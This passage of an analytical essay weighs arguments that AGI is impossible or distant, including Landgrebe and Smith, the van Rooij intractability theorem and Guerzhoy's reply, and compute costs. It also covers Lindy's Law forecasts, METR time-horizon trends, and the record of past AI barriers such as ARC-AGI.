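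But a player who wins as often as she loses multiplies her wealth by √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949 a round, a loss of about 5%. A few very lucky players account for all of the growth, and almost everyone else loses nearly everything over time.

Developers judge a machine learning model by its errors on past data. Those errors are a good estimate of future errors only if future data come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life is non-ergodic and keeps producing situations that no sample of the past represents, so developers can never rely on the estimate.

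Landgrebe and Smith are right that the usual guarantee no longer holds when the distribution changes. But a model without a guarantee may still work well, and an impossibility proof would have to show that it can't. Non-ergodicity by itself doesn't put a process beyond mathematics either, since the gamble is non-ergodic and can be analysed in two lines of arithmetic. They say that this simple example does not generalise to real complex systems. Their case therefore depends on the other features they attribute to these systems, such as dependence on context and the lack of a stable set of possible states.

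#### Their answer to brain emulation

The physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal quantum computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system, which would include a brain. Landgrebe and Smith reply that this is a conjecture about physics, and that even if it is true, a simulation needs the right equations and an exact starting state. For a brain, these must cover some 10²⁶ interacting particles and the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information.

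This is a serious objection to a copy that is exact down to the particle, but Chalmers needs only enough detail to reproduce approximate patterns of behaviour. Nobody yet knows how much detail that is. If it turned out to be every particle, his second premise would be in doubt.

Landgrebe and Smith also say that an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one course of events and could not predict an open environment. But a person also lives through only one course of events and can't predict an open environment, so a simulation with the same limitations would be as intelligent as the person it copied.

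#### Impossible, or impossible so far?

In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university, reviews the argument of Landgrebe and Smith's book. He finds that they claim no mathematical method could ever model complex systems, but give evidence only that no known method can. They compare their result with Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Turing derived a contradiction from the assumption that such a program exists, but Landgrebe and Smith do not derive a contradiction in their argument.

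They argue that a new kind of mathematics would have to be a bigger advance than calculus, and they cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled it out. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority and remarks that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus either.

He also doubts that AGI needs a perfect model. Human drivers have accidents, so a driverless car only has to be about as safe as they are, which doesn't require a mathematical proof of safety. People get by with partial models of the world, and an AI might too.

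Landgrebe and Smith answer in the book that an approximate model of a complex system fails because its results diverge exponentially from reality. That would ruin a prediction of what a particular person will say next month, but it is less clear that it would prevent us from building something that talks as well as a person. A weather simulation, for example, soon diverges from the actual weather but still produces realistic storms.

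In the 2026 essay, Landgrebe and Smith say they do not think the human mind can create the mathematics required, even with the help of computers. They concede that flaws in the tests used to measure AI do not prove their thesis. They also accept that LLMs are computable partial models, and very effective at software engineering when people carefully review the output. Their argument does not settle how capable partial models can become.

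### A proof that learning is intractable

The most precise impossibility argument is a theorem by Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that human thought is a form of computation, and therefore that a computer could in principle reproduce it, but argue that finding the right program by learning from data is intractable.

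A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of its size, *n*. When *n* is 100, a method that takes *n*³ steps needs a million steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, which is too many to be practical.

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw as many samples as she likes of situations and the ways people behave in them. The samples contain no errors, and she can use any method of machine learning, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Her task is to find a program, no longer than some limit *K*, that gives a humanlike response *A*(*s*) to a situation *s* somewhat more often than chance:

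Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*).

Here *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, *B*ₛ is the set of behaviours a person might show in situation *s*, and *n* measures how complex the situations are. The margin ε(*n*) may shrink as *n* grows, but no faster than one over some power of *n*. If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours were humanlike, her program would have to succeed more than 1% of the time. She needs only a modest chance of finding such a program.

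#### How the proof works

The proof uses a problem that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already shown to be intractable. The input is a set of strings of zeros and ones, each labelled 0 or 1. The task is to tell which of two cases holds: either a short, efficient program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin.

Suppose that Dr Ingenia had a tractable learning method. One could give it the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours", then test the resulting program on new strings. If the program beat chance, the labels would have to be predictable, and if repeated attempts all failed, they would almost certainly be unpredictable. Her method would solve Hirahara's problem, which is intractable, so she cannot have such a method.

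Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI made in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind. They add that such systems will be wrong in exponentially many situations, however impressive they look.

#### What the proof leaves out

Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the flaw is in the step that feeds arbitrary labelled strings to Dr Ingenia's method. Her method only has to work on human behaviour, so it could succeed at that and fail on the strings. The theorem therefore shows that no tractable method can learn *every* pattern that a computer could efficiently generate. Computer scientists already knew something close to this. Human behaviour is a particular, highly structured pattern. A record of human chess moves, for example, reflects the rules of chess.

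Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, tests the proof by replacing human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs used to test image recognition. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, but computers have learned to do it. The same reasoning would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

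Learning methods also have built-in tendencies, called inductive biases, that suit them to some patterns more than others. Convolutional neural networks, for instance, are well suited to natural images. A learner with the right biases might be able to learn human behaviour even though it would fail on arbitrary data.

A defender could repair the proof by pointing out that people can carry out complicated algorithms, some of which may be impossible to learn from examples. Guerzhoy answers that people usually do this with pen and paper. Learning may become easier if the data include the intermediate steps. If someone removes the steps on purpose, the problem becomes artificial, like predicting coded messages without the key.

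The 2024 proof does not establish that learning human behaviour is intractable, or that nobody will ever find the right biases. Both may still be true, and he does not claim to have shown that learning human behaviour is tractable.

Hard problems can also be manageable in practice. Intractability results of this kind concern the worst cases and depend on unproven assumptions related to P ≠ NP, roughly the conjecture that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, argues that AI and other advances already provide most of the benefits people would expect from P = NP, while secret codes remain unbroken.

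Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds an argument from evolution. The Earth is a physical system that produced creatures with language. If no physical process can tractably do that, then either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here, and the selection effect that Shulman and Bostrom describe may hide how unlikely it was. This counts against the view that minds are intractable to produce by any means. It counts less against van Rooij and colleagues, whose theorem concerns learning from samples of human behaviour. Evolution had no such samples to copy, and an engineer who emulated a brain would use information about its structure.

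### A ceiling above the human level

Superintelligence could also face a permanent obstacle even if human-level AI is possible. Chalmers thinks the most serious candidate is diminishing returns. Suppose the first AI to surpass people is 10% more intelligent than they are, it designs one 5% better than itself, and each later gain is half the one before. The gains would never stop, but AI would never become more than about 21% more intelligent than people.

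Chalmers expects that intelligence above the human level is possible, because small differences in ability seem to produce large differences in what people can design. Turing, for example, helped invent the computer, while the average person invents nothing comparable. Chalmers also thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach the upper limit of intelligence. Neither point rules out a limit somewhat above the human level. Even then, machines that thought much faster than people could have some of the same effects as more intelligent ones.

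### Possible at what price?

Van Rooij and colleagues quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that "possible in principle bakes no bread". For most purposes, an AI that would cost more than anyone will ever pay is as unattainable as one that would break a law of nature.

In his blog post *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Tim Dettmers complains that discussions of AGI often neglect "the physical reality of computation". Chips need time and energy to move data as well as to do arithmetic. For decades engineers made computing cheaper largely by shrinking transistors, which they cannot make smaller than a few atoms. If each improvement in AI takes several times as much computing as the last, and computing stops getting cheaper, progress could become too expensive to continue.

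An obstacle that would only have delayed AI can become more lasting if progress stops too soon. Suppose, using invented figures, that training an AGI would cost $1 trillion at today's prices and that nobody will pay more than $10 billion. The price has to fall by a factor of 100. If better chips halve it every two years, that takes about 13 years, and the obstacle is only a delay. If chips stop improving after six years, the price stays at $125 billion and the AGI is never built, although building it remains possible throughout.

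This argument applies to present chips, not to intelligence in general. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics allows human-level intelligence on very little power. Chalmers thinks human thought is unlikely to be close to the physical limits.

Present chips are also far from those limits. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer calculated the least energy a computer must use to erase one bit, which at room temperature is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A modern AI chip uses around 10⁻¹² joules for each arithmetic operation, hundreds of millions of times as much. The comparison is rough because one operation involves many bits. Nobody knows how to build a practical machine that comes near Landauer's minimum.

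Better algorithms could also help. In the invented example, an algorithm that needed a thirteenth as much computing would bring the $125 billion project within budget even if chips didn't improve.

Still, the brain's efficiency does not show that people can manufacture anything similar at an acceptable price. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce the brain. If conventional chips stopped improving, researchers might need a different kind of hardware, and physics does not guarantee that they would find it within a decade or that investors would pay for the search.

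## How long should an obstacle be expected to last?

An obstacle that people can overcome may still last two years or sixty. Engineers know roughly how long a power station takes to build because they have built others, but nobody can estimate how long a missing discovery will take that way. Alexander uses Lindy's Law, the rule that something of unknown lifespan will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far. He applies it to estimate how long researchers will take to find a new paradigm (*New Paradigms Won't Save You*) and how long AI will keep improving at its present pace (*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten).

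### Where the rule comes from

Alexander explains the rule with a geyser. A walker who knows nothing about geysers passes one that, according to a sign, last erupted 100,000 years ago. It is unlikely to erupt in the next hour, because the walker would have to have arrived at the very end of a very long cycle. If the last eruption had instead been ten minutes ago, another within the hour would be quite likely.

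To put this in numbers, let *T* be how long the wait has lasted and *D* how long it will last in total. If the observer arrives at a random moment, the fraction of the wait already past, *T*/*D*, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The wait ends within *t* more years if *D* is at most *T* + *t*, which means that the fraction is at least *T*/(*T* + *t*). The chance of that is

1 − *T*/(*T* + *t*) = *t*/(*T* + *t*).

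The first geyser has about one chance in 880 million of erupting within the hour. The second has a chance of 60/70, or 86%.

Alexander uses this formula to estimate a 25% chance of a new paradigm within three to five years. In May 2026, nine years had passed since the transformer, which gives a 3/(9 + 3) = 25% chance within three years. Counting instead from the start of modern deep learning, sixteen years earlier, gives a 25% chance within about five years. He also applies the formula to the rapid improvement in AI that most people date from 2019. That trend had lasted seven years, so the formula gives a 2/(7 + 2) = 22% chance that it ends within another two.

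### How deep is the missing idea?

Alexander's list of landmarks also includes the multi-layer perceptron of 1967, a neural network with at least one layer of artificial neurons between input and output. He gives no forecast for an idea that fundamental, but the same formula can be used to calculate one.

| The missing idea is as big as | Wait so far | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | Chance within ten years |
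|---|---|---|---|---|
| The transformer (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 53% |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years | 38% |
| The multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years | 14% |

A critic who thinks the field went wrong in the 1960s can therefore accept Lindy's Law and still expect AGI to be a long way off.

The size of the missing idea can matter more than whether AI needs one. In 2022, Marcus's *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* put the chance that it does at 90%, compared with Alexander's 60%. Suppose AGI has a 50% chance (an invented figure) of arriving within five years if it needs no new paradigm, and otherwise arrives as soon as someone finds the missing idea. If that idea is as big as the transformer, the chance of AGI within five years is 41% using Alexander's estimate and 37% using Marcus's. If it is as big as the multi-layer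 perceptron, those chances fall to 25% and 12%.

AGI might also need two advances. Suppose each is as big as the transformer and the search for the second can't start until the first is found. Lindy's Law gives no estimate for a wait that hasn't begun, so assume that the second wait has the same odds as the first and is independent of it. The chance of having found both then reaches 25% after 12 years, compared with three years for a single advance, and 50% after 28 years, compared with nine. If researchers could look for both at once, the chance of finding both within *t* years would be (*t*/(9 + *t*))², which reaches 25% after nine years.

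Even if AGI requires only one more advance, the next major advance may not be the right one. Alexander's 25% is the chance of at least one discovery as important as the transformer within three years. If each such discovery has an even chance of being the one required for AGI, the chance of making the required discovery in that time is about 13%.

### A median without a mean

Under Lindy's Law very long waits are common enough to make the average wait infinite. The chance of still waiting after *t* more years is *T*/(*T* + *t*). Adding up these chances as far as some cut-off *L* gives the average wait, with every wait longer than *L* counted as *L*:

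*T* × ln(1 + *L*/*T*).

This average grows without limit as the cut-off *L* grows. For the nine-year wait, it is 22 years with a cut-off of a century, 42 years with a cut-off of a thousand years and 105 years with a cut-off of a million. The median is nine years throughout. Alexander writes that a process will continue "on average" about as long as it already has, but this is true only of the median. An expected delay, which someone might want to multiply by a yearly cost, depends mostly on the cut-off.

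Other versions of the rule give a finite mean wait. Alexander assumes a Pareto distribution, one of a family with long tails, and admits that he doesn't know what this means for AI. In this family, the chance of still waiting after a further time *t* is *T*/(*T* + *t*) raised to some power, and the geyser argument uses a power of one. With a power of two, the mean remaining wait is *T*. The chance that the seven-year trend ends within two years then rises from 22% to 40%, which weakens his case that progress will continue. The chance of a transformer-sized advance within three years also rises, from 25% to 44%, which strengthens his case that a new paradigm could come soon.

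### When the moment is not random

The derivation fails if the observer did not arrive at a random moment. A wedding guest who applied the rule an hour into the marriage would give it an even chance of ending within the next hour. The rule also leaves out what people know about typical lifespans, so it would give a man of 80 an even chance of reaching 160.

With AI, it is hard to know which date to count from. Alexander chose his landmarks in hindsight. In 2018 few people would have ranked the transformer alongside deep learning, and its successor may already be in a paper that nobody has followed up. Recent advances may also look bigger now than they will in 2050. The gaps between his landmarks are 43, seven, five and two years, and some of that acceleration could come from including smaller discoveries closer to the present.

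The longest gap between advances provides a rough test of Lindy's Law. In 1976, nine years after the multi-layer perceptron, the law would have given even odds of an equally deep advance by 1985. Alexander dates the next one to 2010. The law would have given a 21% chance of a wait that long, so this one case doesn't refute it.

### More researchers and harder problems

Easy discoveries tend to come first, which is a reason to expect the next paradigm to take longer than the last. Alexander replies that fields also gain researchers, which usually keeps the time between advances roughly constant. He expects AI systems to add to the research effort too, and concludes that Lindy's Law gives a useful upper bound on how long the next paradigm will take.

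Instead of Lindy's Law, one could assume a constant rate of discovery. If advances arrive at random, on average once every nine years, the chance of one within three years is 28%, close to Alexander's 25%. But the chance of waiting more than 50 years is 15% under Lindy's Law and less than 0.5% at a constant rate. If the missing idea is deeper than he supposes, his figures are not an upper bound under either assumption.

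Counting research effort instead of years changes the answer much more. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the amount of research doubles every three years. Most of the research since 1967 would then be recent, and researchers would add another third to the total in about 15 months. Even an idea as deep as the multi-layer perceptron would have a 25% chance of turning up in that time, whereas counting years gives the same chance over 20 years. Lindy's Law doesn't determine whether to count effort or years. Counting effort is too optimistic if most new researchers are improving LLMs rather than looking for alternatives, or if ideas become harder to find.

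In the autumn of 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, studied how much AI was adding to research at the AI company Anthropic. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can check little of this.

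The doubling concerns progress within the present paradigm. If the search for a new paradigm also went twice as fast from now on, every figure in the table's 25% and 50% columns would halve. But finding a new paradigm probably depends more on the kind of judgement needed to design new tests of AI than on writing code quickly. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked AI models to design such tests, and its staff judged none of the designs useful.

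### Calling the bend too early

The Astral Codex Ten essay describes several forecasts that a trend was about to level off. United Nations forecasters repeatedly predicted that the decline in birth rates would slow, but rates in many countries kept falling steadily. Each year, the International Energy Agency predicted in its *World Energy Outlook* that growth in solar power would flatten, but the growth continued. Birth rates can't fall forever, and Alexander thinks South Korea's may have levelled off in 2025, but the forecasters predicted the change much too early.

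He picked these cases because the forecasters were wrong, so they don't show how often such forecasts fail. Forecasts that assume a trend will continue can also fail. The growth rate of the world's population peaked in the 1960s, and anyone who extended the curve from then would have predicted far more people than there are now.

Alexander's example of a trend that stopped is the speed record for aircraft. It rose through several generations of engine, from propellers to jets, and each generation improved until it reached its limits. The SR-71, an American spy plane, set the present jet record of about 3,500 km/h in 1976. Faster flight was already possible, since the rocket-powered X-15 had flown at twice that speed in 1967. Alexander attributes the long standstill partly to a lack of economic and regulatory will to develop anything better. He writes that a good engineer could have worked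 out the engine's limit, and a good economist could have predicted that no country would pay for the next one. The example shows that a new technology won't always arrive when an old one reaches its limits, though AI companies currently have far more reason to pay for a successor than air forces did.

### The Wharton curve

Alexander puts a paper from the Wharton School first among the mistaken forecasts. The paper concerns METR's "time horizon", an estimate of how long a software task can be before an AI fails at it half the time. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes skilled people. Its original study found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

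Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to 15 leading models. Its inflection point, where growth begins to slow, fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. This kind of S-curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. GPT-5, released two months after that date, managed tasks of about two hours and 17 minutes, so the curve's ceiling cannot have been much above four and a half hours.

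METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart on 20 February 2026, two weeks after the date on the preprint. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the model's estimated task length was about 12 hours. The uncertainty ranged from 5.3 to 66 hours, but even the lowest figure was above the ceiling. Cotra, who works at METR, had also guessed too low. In January she had extended the trend to about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March she considered that forecast much too conservative.

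Ge and colleagues offered the curve to show how fragile the existing forecasts were, not as a firm forecast, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. They also built a more detailed model that multiplies two S-curves, one for the ability of a basic LLM and one for the gains from training it to reason step by step. In their fit, growth in basic ability began to slow in November 2024, and growth in reasoning would begin to slow in June 2026. Until about July 2026 this model predicted much the same as METR's exponential, so the February result did not refute it. Later results count against it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found no plateau in November 2026, and Newsroom America reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially. Models remained weaker on tasks that require judgement.

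#### Why early data cannot locate the ceiling

The sceptical essay *Large language models are not improving exponentially* rightly points out that an S-curve and an exponential predict very different futures. But early data can't easily distinguish them, because an S-curve well below its ceiling looks just like an exponential. The same data also fit an S-curve with a higher ceiling and a later bend. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives this as a reason not to fit S-curves, since tiny changes in the data lead to very different ceilings. The same problem affects those who expect exponential growth to continue. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* finds four reasonable curves that fit the record equally well but give very different forecasts.

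At recent speeds, even a large error about the ceiling changes the date of the bend only a little. According to the same analysis, task length has been doubling about every 4.3 months, so multiplying the ceiling by a thousand adds ten doublings and delays the bend by about three and a half years. A forecaster who knows that AI progress must eventually slow, but not whether it will slow at tasks that take a day or tasks that take several years, knows very little about how far AI will get.

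The shape of the curve also depends on the units. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that moving from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Progress on METR's tasks also may not carry over to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's trend with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The trend on tests could therefore continue for years without showing how close AI is to replacing a researcher.

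### Where would a new paradigm start?

Alexander has a further reason to expect only a short delay. He thinks new paradigms have mattered because they let scaling continue after an old method stopped improving with more computing power. So if LLMs stall, he expects progress to resume after a few months, from where LLMs left off and at the same rate.

Recent history offers some support. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models. Ge and colleagues also think reasoning took over as gains in basic ability slowed, though they draw the opposite conclusion about the future. A participant in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* took the release of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, as evidence that laboratories are willing to change their methods when returns diminish. But reasoning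 models are still LLMs, so their success is weak evidence that laboratories could replace LLMs within months.

Critics answer that the flat stretches between stacked S-curves could be long, because nothing guarantees that each new method will appear just as the previous one runs out. AI funding and interest slumped for years in the 1970s and again from the late 1980s, though computer chess kept improving through both slumps. People looking back at a smooth overall trend also tend to overlook fields where no replacement method arrived, because the trends in those fields ended.

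Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, rejects the idea that progress under a new paradigm would continue at the old rate. He doubts that LLMs will ever be able to found and run a large company without human help, and expects AGI to use a learning method more like that of the human brain's cortex. Such a system would not start by imitating text, so it would have to learn a great deal before it could do anything that LLMs can't, and it would look irrelevant for a long time. Byrnes thinks that most of the work would be over once the system became impressive, and that superintelligence would follow within two years, perhaps almost at once. He guesses that a single gaming graphics card could be enough to train an AGI.

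On this view, a long quiet period is not evidence that the remaining wait will be long. The usual objection is that very profitable technologies rarely improve so suddenly, because people find and sell worse versions first. Byrnes concedes that such jumps are rare but gives examples of simple ideas that people missed for a long time, such as wheels on suitcases. He also argues that the cortex proves a powerful learning method exists. But researchers have studied the brain for decades without finding that method, so its existence does little to show when they will.

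Cheap computing is a separate reason to think a new paradigm could come fairly soon. By one rough estimate, a training run that uses as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime costs about $200,000, so many groups can afford to experiment at that scale. The person who made the estimate doubts that such considerations alone justify more than a 25% chance of a new paradigm within ten years. Lindy's Law gives a 53% chance of an idea as big as the transformer in that time.

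### Forecasting from the causes

Alexander recommends Lindy's Law only for people who don't understand the process they are forecasting, since anyone who does should use what they know. Several forecasters have built models that project computing power and research effort, estimate how quickly these improve AI, and count the improved AI as extra researchers. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions one such model, built by a METR researcher to estimate when AI will do nearly all AI research.

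*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) uses a similar chain of causes to interpret METR's study of Anthropic. In this chain, better AI supplies more research labour, which increases total research effort, which produces better AI. Davidson thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed. The second link could still fail, because researchers also need computing power for experiments. He argues that a twofold speed-up rules out the view that a shortage of computing power would stop progress almost immediately, but that a shortage could still stop it later.

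Forecasters can use a model of this kind to identify in advance what would slow progress. *METR Time Horizons*, written early in 2026, attributes the recent speed of improvement to reinforcement learning, in which an AI practises tasks and developers reward its successes. A laboratory that uses 1% of its computing power for this training can raise the amount tenfold almost at once. Once the training takes up a large share, it can grow only as fast as the laboratory's total computing power. The essay therefore predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. Lindy's Law would give the same odds of a slowdown whether that share was 1% or 90%.

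Such models are weak because they include only the causes someone has thought of. A model of LLM progress built in 2023 from the supply of text and the cost of larger models could have predicted a plateau, because it would have left out the gains from reasoning. Forecasters can see a data shortage more easily than an invention that will make the data unnecessary. Lindy's Law doesn't have this bias towards visible obstacles, because its estimates don't depend on any specific obstacle.

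The better method for forecasting how long an obstacle will last depends on the obstacle. People know how long factories and power lines take to build, so for a shortage of chips or electricity, a forecast based on those times should be more reliable than one based on the age of the shortage. For an idea that nobody has had, there may be little to use except the record of earlier searches. A forecast for AGI may need both methods, because a new paradigm that arrives in 2030 would still have to run on the chips available then.

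## Which claimed barriers in AI fell, and which lasted?

Forecasters can also check how earlier claims turned out. Critics have been naming barriers to AI since the 1950s. Many of those barriers have fallen, and others have lasted much longer than optimists promised.

### Three early claims

#### Machine translation

In 1960 the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, one of the first people to work full time on machine translation, argued that computers could never translate as well as a professional without human help. His example was the sentence "The box was in the pen," from a story about a boy looking for his toy box. A reader knows that this pen is a playpen, because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. A dictionary lists both meanings, and grammar doesn't help to choose between them. Bar-Hillel wrote that no "existing or imaginable" program could make the choice. He considered whether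 programmers could supply an encyclopaedia of facts about the world, and called the idea "utterly chimerical".

Machine translation became useful for narrow purposes fairly soon. A Canadian system called METEO began translating weather bulletins in 1977. Machines took much longer to handle sentences like Bar-Hillel's. In 2012 the computer scientist Hector Levesque and colleagues proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of puzzles in which the right reading also depends on everyday knowledge. In 2019 language models scored above 90% on it, 59 years after Bar-Hillel's paper. LLMs now translate between widely spoken languages well enough for most purposes, though courts and publishers still have people check the results.

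Bar-Hillel was right that good translation takes knowledge of the world, but he wrongly assumed that people would have to write that knowledge down for the machine. Robert Wright explains in an excerpt from his book *The God Test* in Fortune (2026) that LLMs start training without anything like a dictionary and develop their own way of representing what words mean. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in a 2018 lecture that such a system has plenty of linguistic knowledge, but people did not put it there.

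#### Perceptrons

*Perceptrons* (1969), by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, contains proofs about what simple neural networks cannot do. A perceptron of the simplest kind multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and answers "yes" if the total is above a threshold *θ*. Suppose there are two inputs, each 0 or 1, and the answer should be "yes" when exactly one of them is 1. The weights then have to satisfy

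*w*₁ > *θ*, *w*₂ > *θ* and *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ *θ*.

The answer must also be "no" when both inputs are 0, so *θ* cannot be negative. But if each weight is above *θ*, their sum is above 2*θ*, which is at least *θ*. That contradicts the last condition, so no choice of weights works.

This 1969 proof still holds, so the obstacle is permanent for that kind of machine. A network with one more layer avoids it. One unit detects that at least one input is 1, another detects that both are, and the output is "yes" if only the first unit is active. Minsky and Papert knew that extra layers helped, but nobody had a good general method of training them. They reported an "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile" and invited other researchers to test it.

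In 1986, 17 years after the book, David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation could train such networks. Backpropagation works out how much each weight contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. In 2012, 43 years after the book, a deep network called AlexNet won the leading image recognition contest by a wide margin, and most of the field switched to neural networks.

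#### Combinatorial explosion

In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for the British research council that funded it. He blamed much of the field's disappointing record on combinatorial explosion, the way the number of possibilities multiplies with every step a program looks ahead. He doubted that general methods would overcome the problem, though he offered no proof that it was permanent.

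Chess shows how severe the problem is. A typical position allows about 35 moves, so looking five moves ahead for each player means considering 35¹⁰, or nearly 3 million billion, sequences. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined some 200 million positions a second and would have needed about 160 days to get through them all. Programmers in 1973 already knew how to skip lines of play that could not affect the choice of move. In the best case, this method cuts the number to about 100 million, which Deep Blue could examine in half a second. Computers in 1973 were far too slow to take full advantage of the method.

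Go allows about 250 moves in a typical position, and at Deep Blue's speed the same search would take nearly three hours even with perfect skipping. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a leading professional in 2016 by training neural networks to pick out promising moves and judge positions. Computers won at chess 24 years after Lighthill's report and at Go 43 years after it. The combinatorial explosion remains, and no computer can search either game to the end.

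The enthusiasts of the time were no better at predicting dates. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) records that Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 29 years longer than that. Bar-Hillel, Minsky and Papert, and Lighthill were all right about what researchers could do at the time and for many years afterwards. Declining to invest in fully automatic translation in 1960, for example, would have remained a sound decision for the rest of an investor's career.

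### Chollet's puzzles

Recent barriers have fallen much faster. François Chollet published the test now called ARC-AGI-1 in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. People find most of the puzzles easy. Chollet argued that LLMs relied too heavily on patterns from their training data, and that making them bigger would not enable them to handle new problems. He considered the barrier temporary and co-founded a prize in 2024 for overcoming it.

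For several years the scores supported him. The best GPT models went from 0% in 2020 to only 5% in 2024, according to remarks by Chollet that Willison (2024) quotes. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computing power. Although OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles, Chollet called the result a surprising and important jump and said that everyone's intuitions about AI would need updating. The barrier had lasted five years, and the model that got past it was a reasoning model, trained by a different method, so Chollet may well have been right that size alone would not be enough.

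A harder set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, followed in March 2025. The version of o3 that OpenAI released that spring scored about 3% on it. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,455 teams entered the 2025 contest and the best scored 24%. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 89.2%.

ARC-AGI-3, released in spring 2026, consists of small games without instructions. The player has to explore, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests on 458 people and presents the results as a "receipt" for the claim that AGI does not yet exist. That May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported that the two models scored 0.43% and 0.18%, respectively. The best score reached 7.78% on 9 July and 30.16% on 24 July. In early September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%.

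That figure depends on the software connecting the model to the games. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% when OpenAI's own software preserved its hidden reasoning between turns. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises OpenAI for using the higher score to declare that AGI had arrived. But even 62.7% was far above any model's score in the spring.

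ARC Prize also admits that one of its predictions failed. Its staff expected AI to keep needing many more moves than people to work out a new game, even once it could win. But with OpenAI's software, Astra used fewer moves than the typical human player on 96% of levels.

As of 20 November 2026, the ARC Prize results page lists GPT-6.2 with the highest score on each version of its benchmark: 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 100% on ARC-AGI-3. The organisation does not conclude that AGI has arrived. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and notes that its games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of life.

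### Running out of text

In 2022 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in the field, estimated that developers would probably use up the world's high-quality text before 2026. Two years later they revised the date to between 2026 and 2032. They thought developers might overcome the shortage, for example by having AI generate text or by getting models to learn more from the same amount. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, expected more trouble, saying in December 2024 that the field had reached "peak data" and that training on ever more internet text would end.

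Laboratories responded by generating synthetic text with existing models and by putting much more effort into reinforcement learning, so that models learn from practice as well as from what people have written. Laboratories can also reuse text, since Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training on the same text up to four times helps almost as much as training on new text. Models now use more computing power on each answer. The predicted stall had not happened by late 2026.

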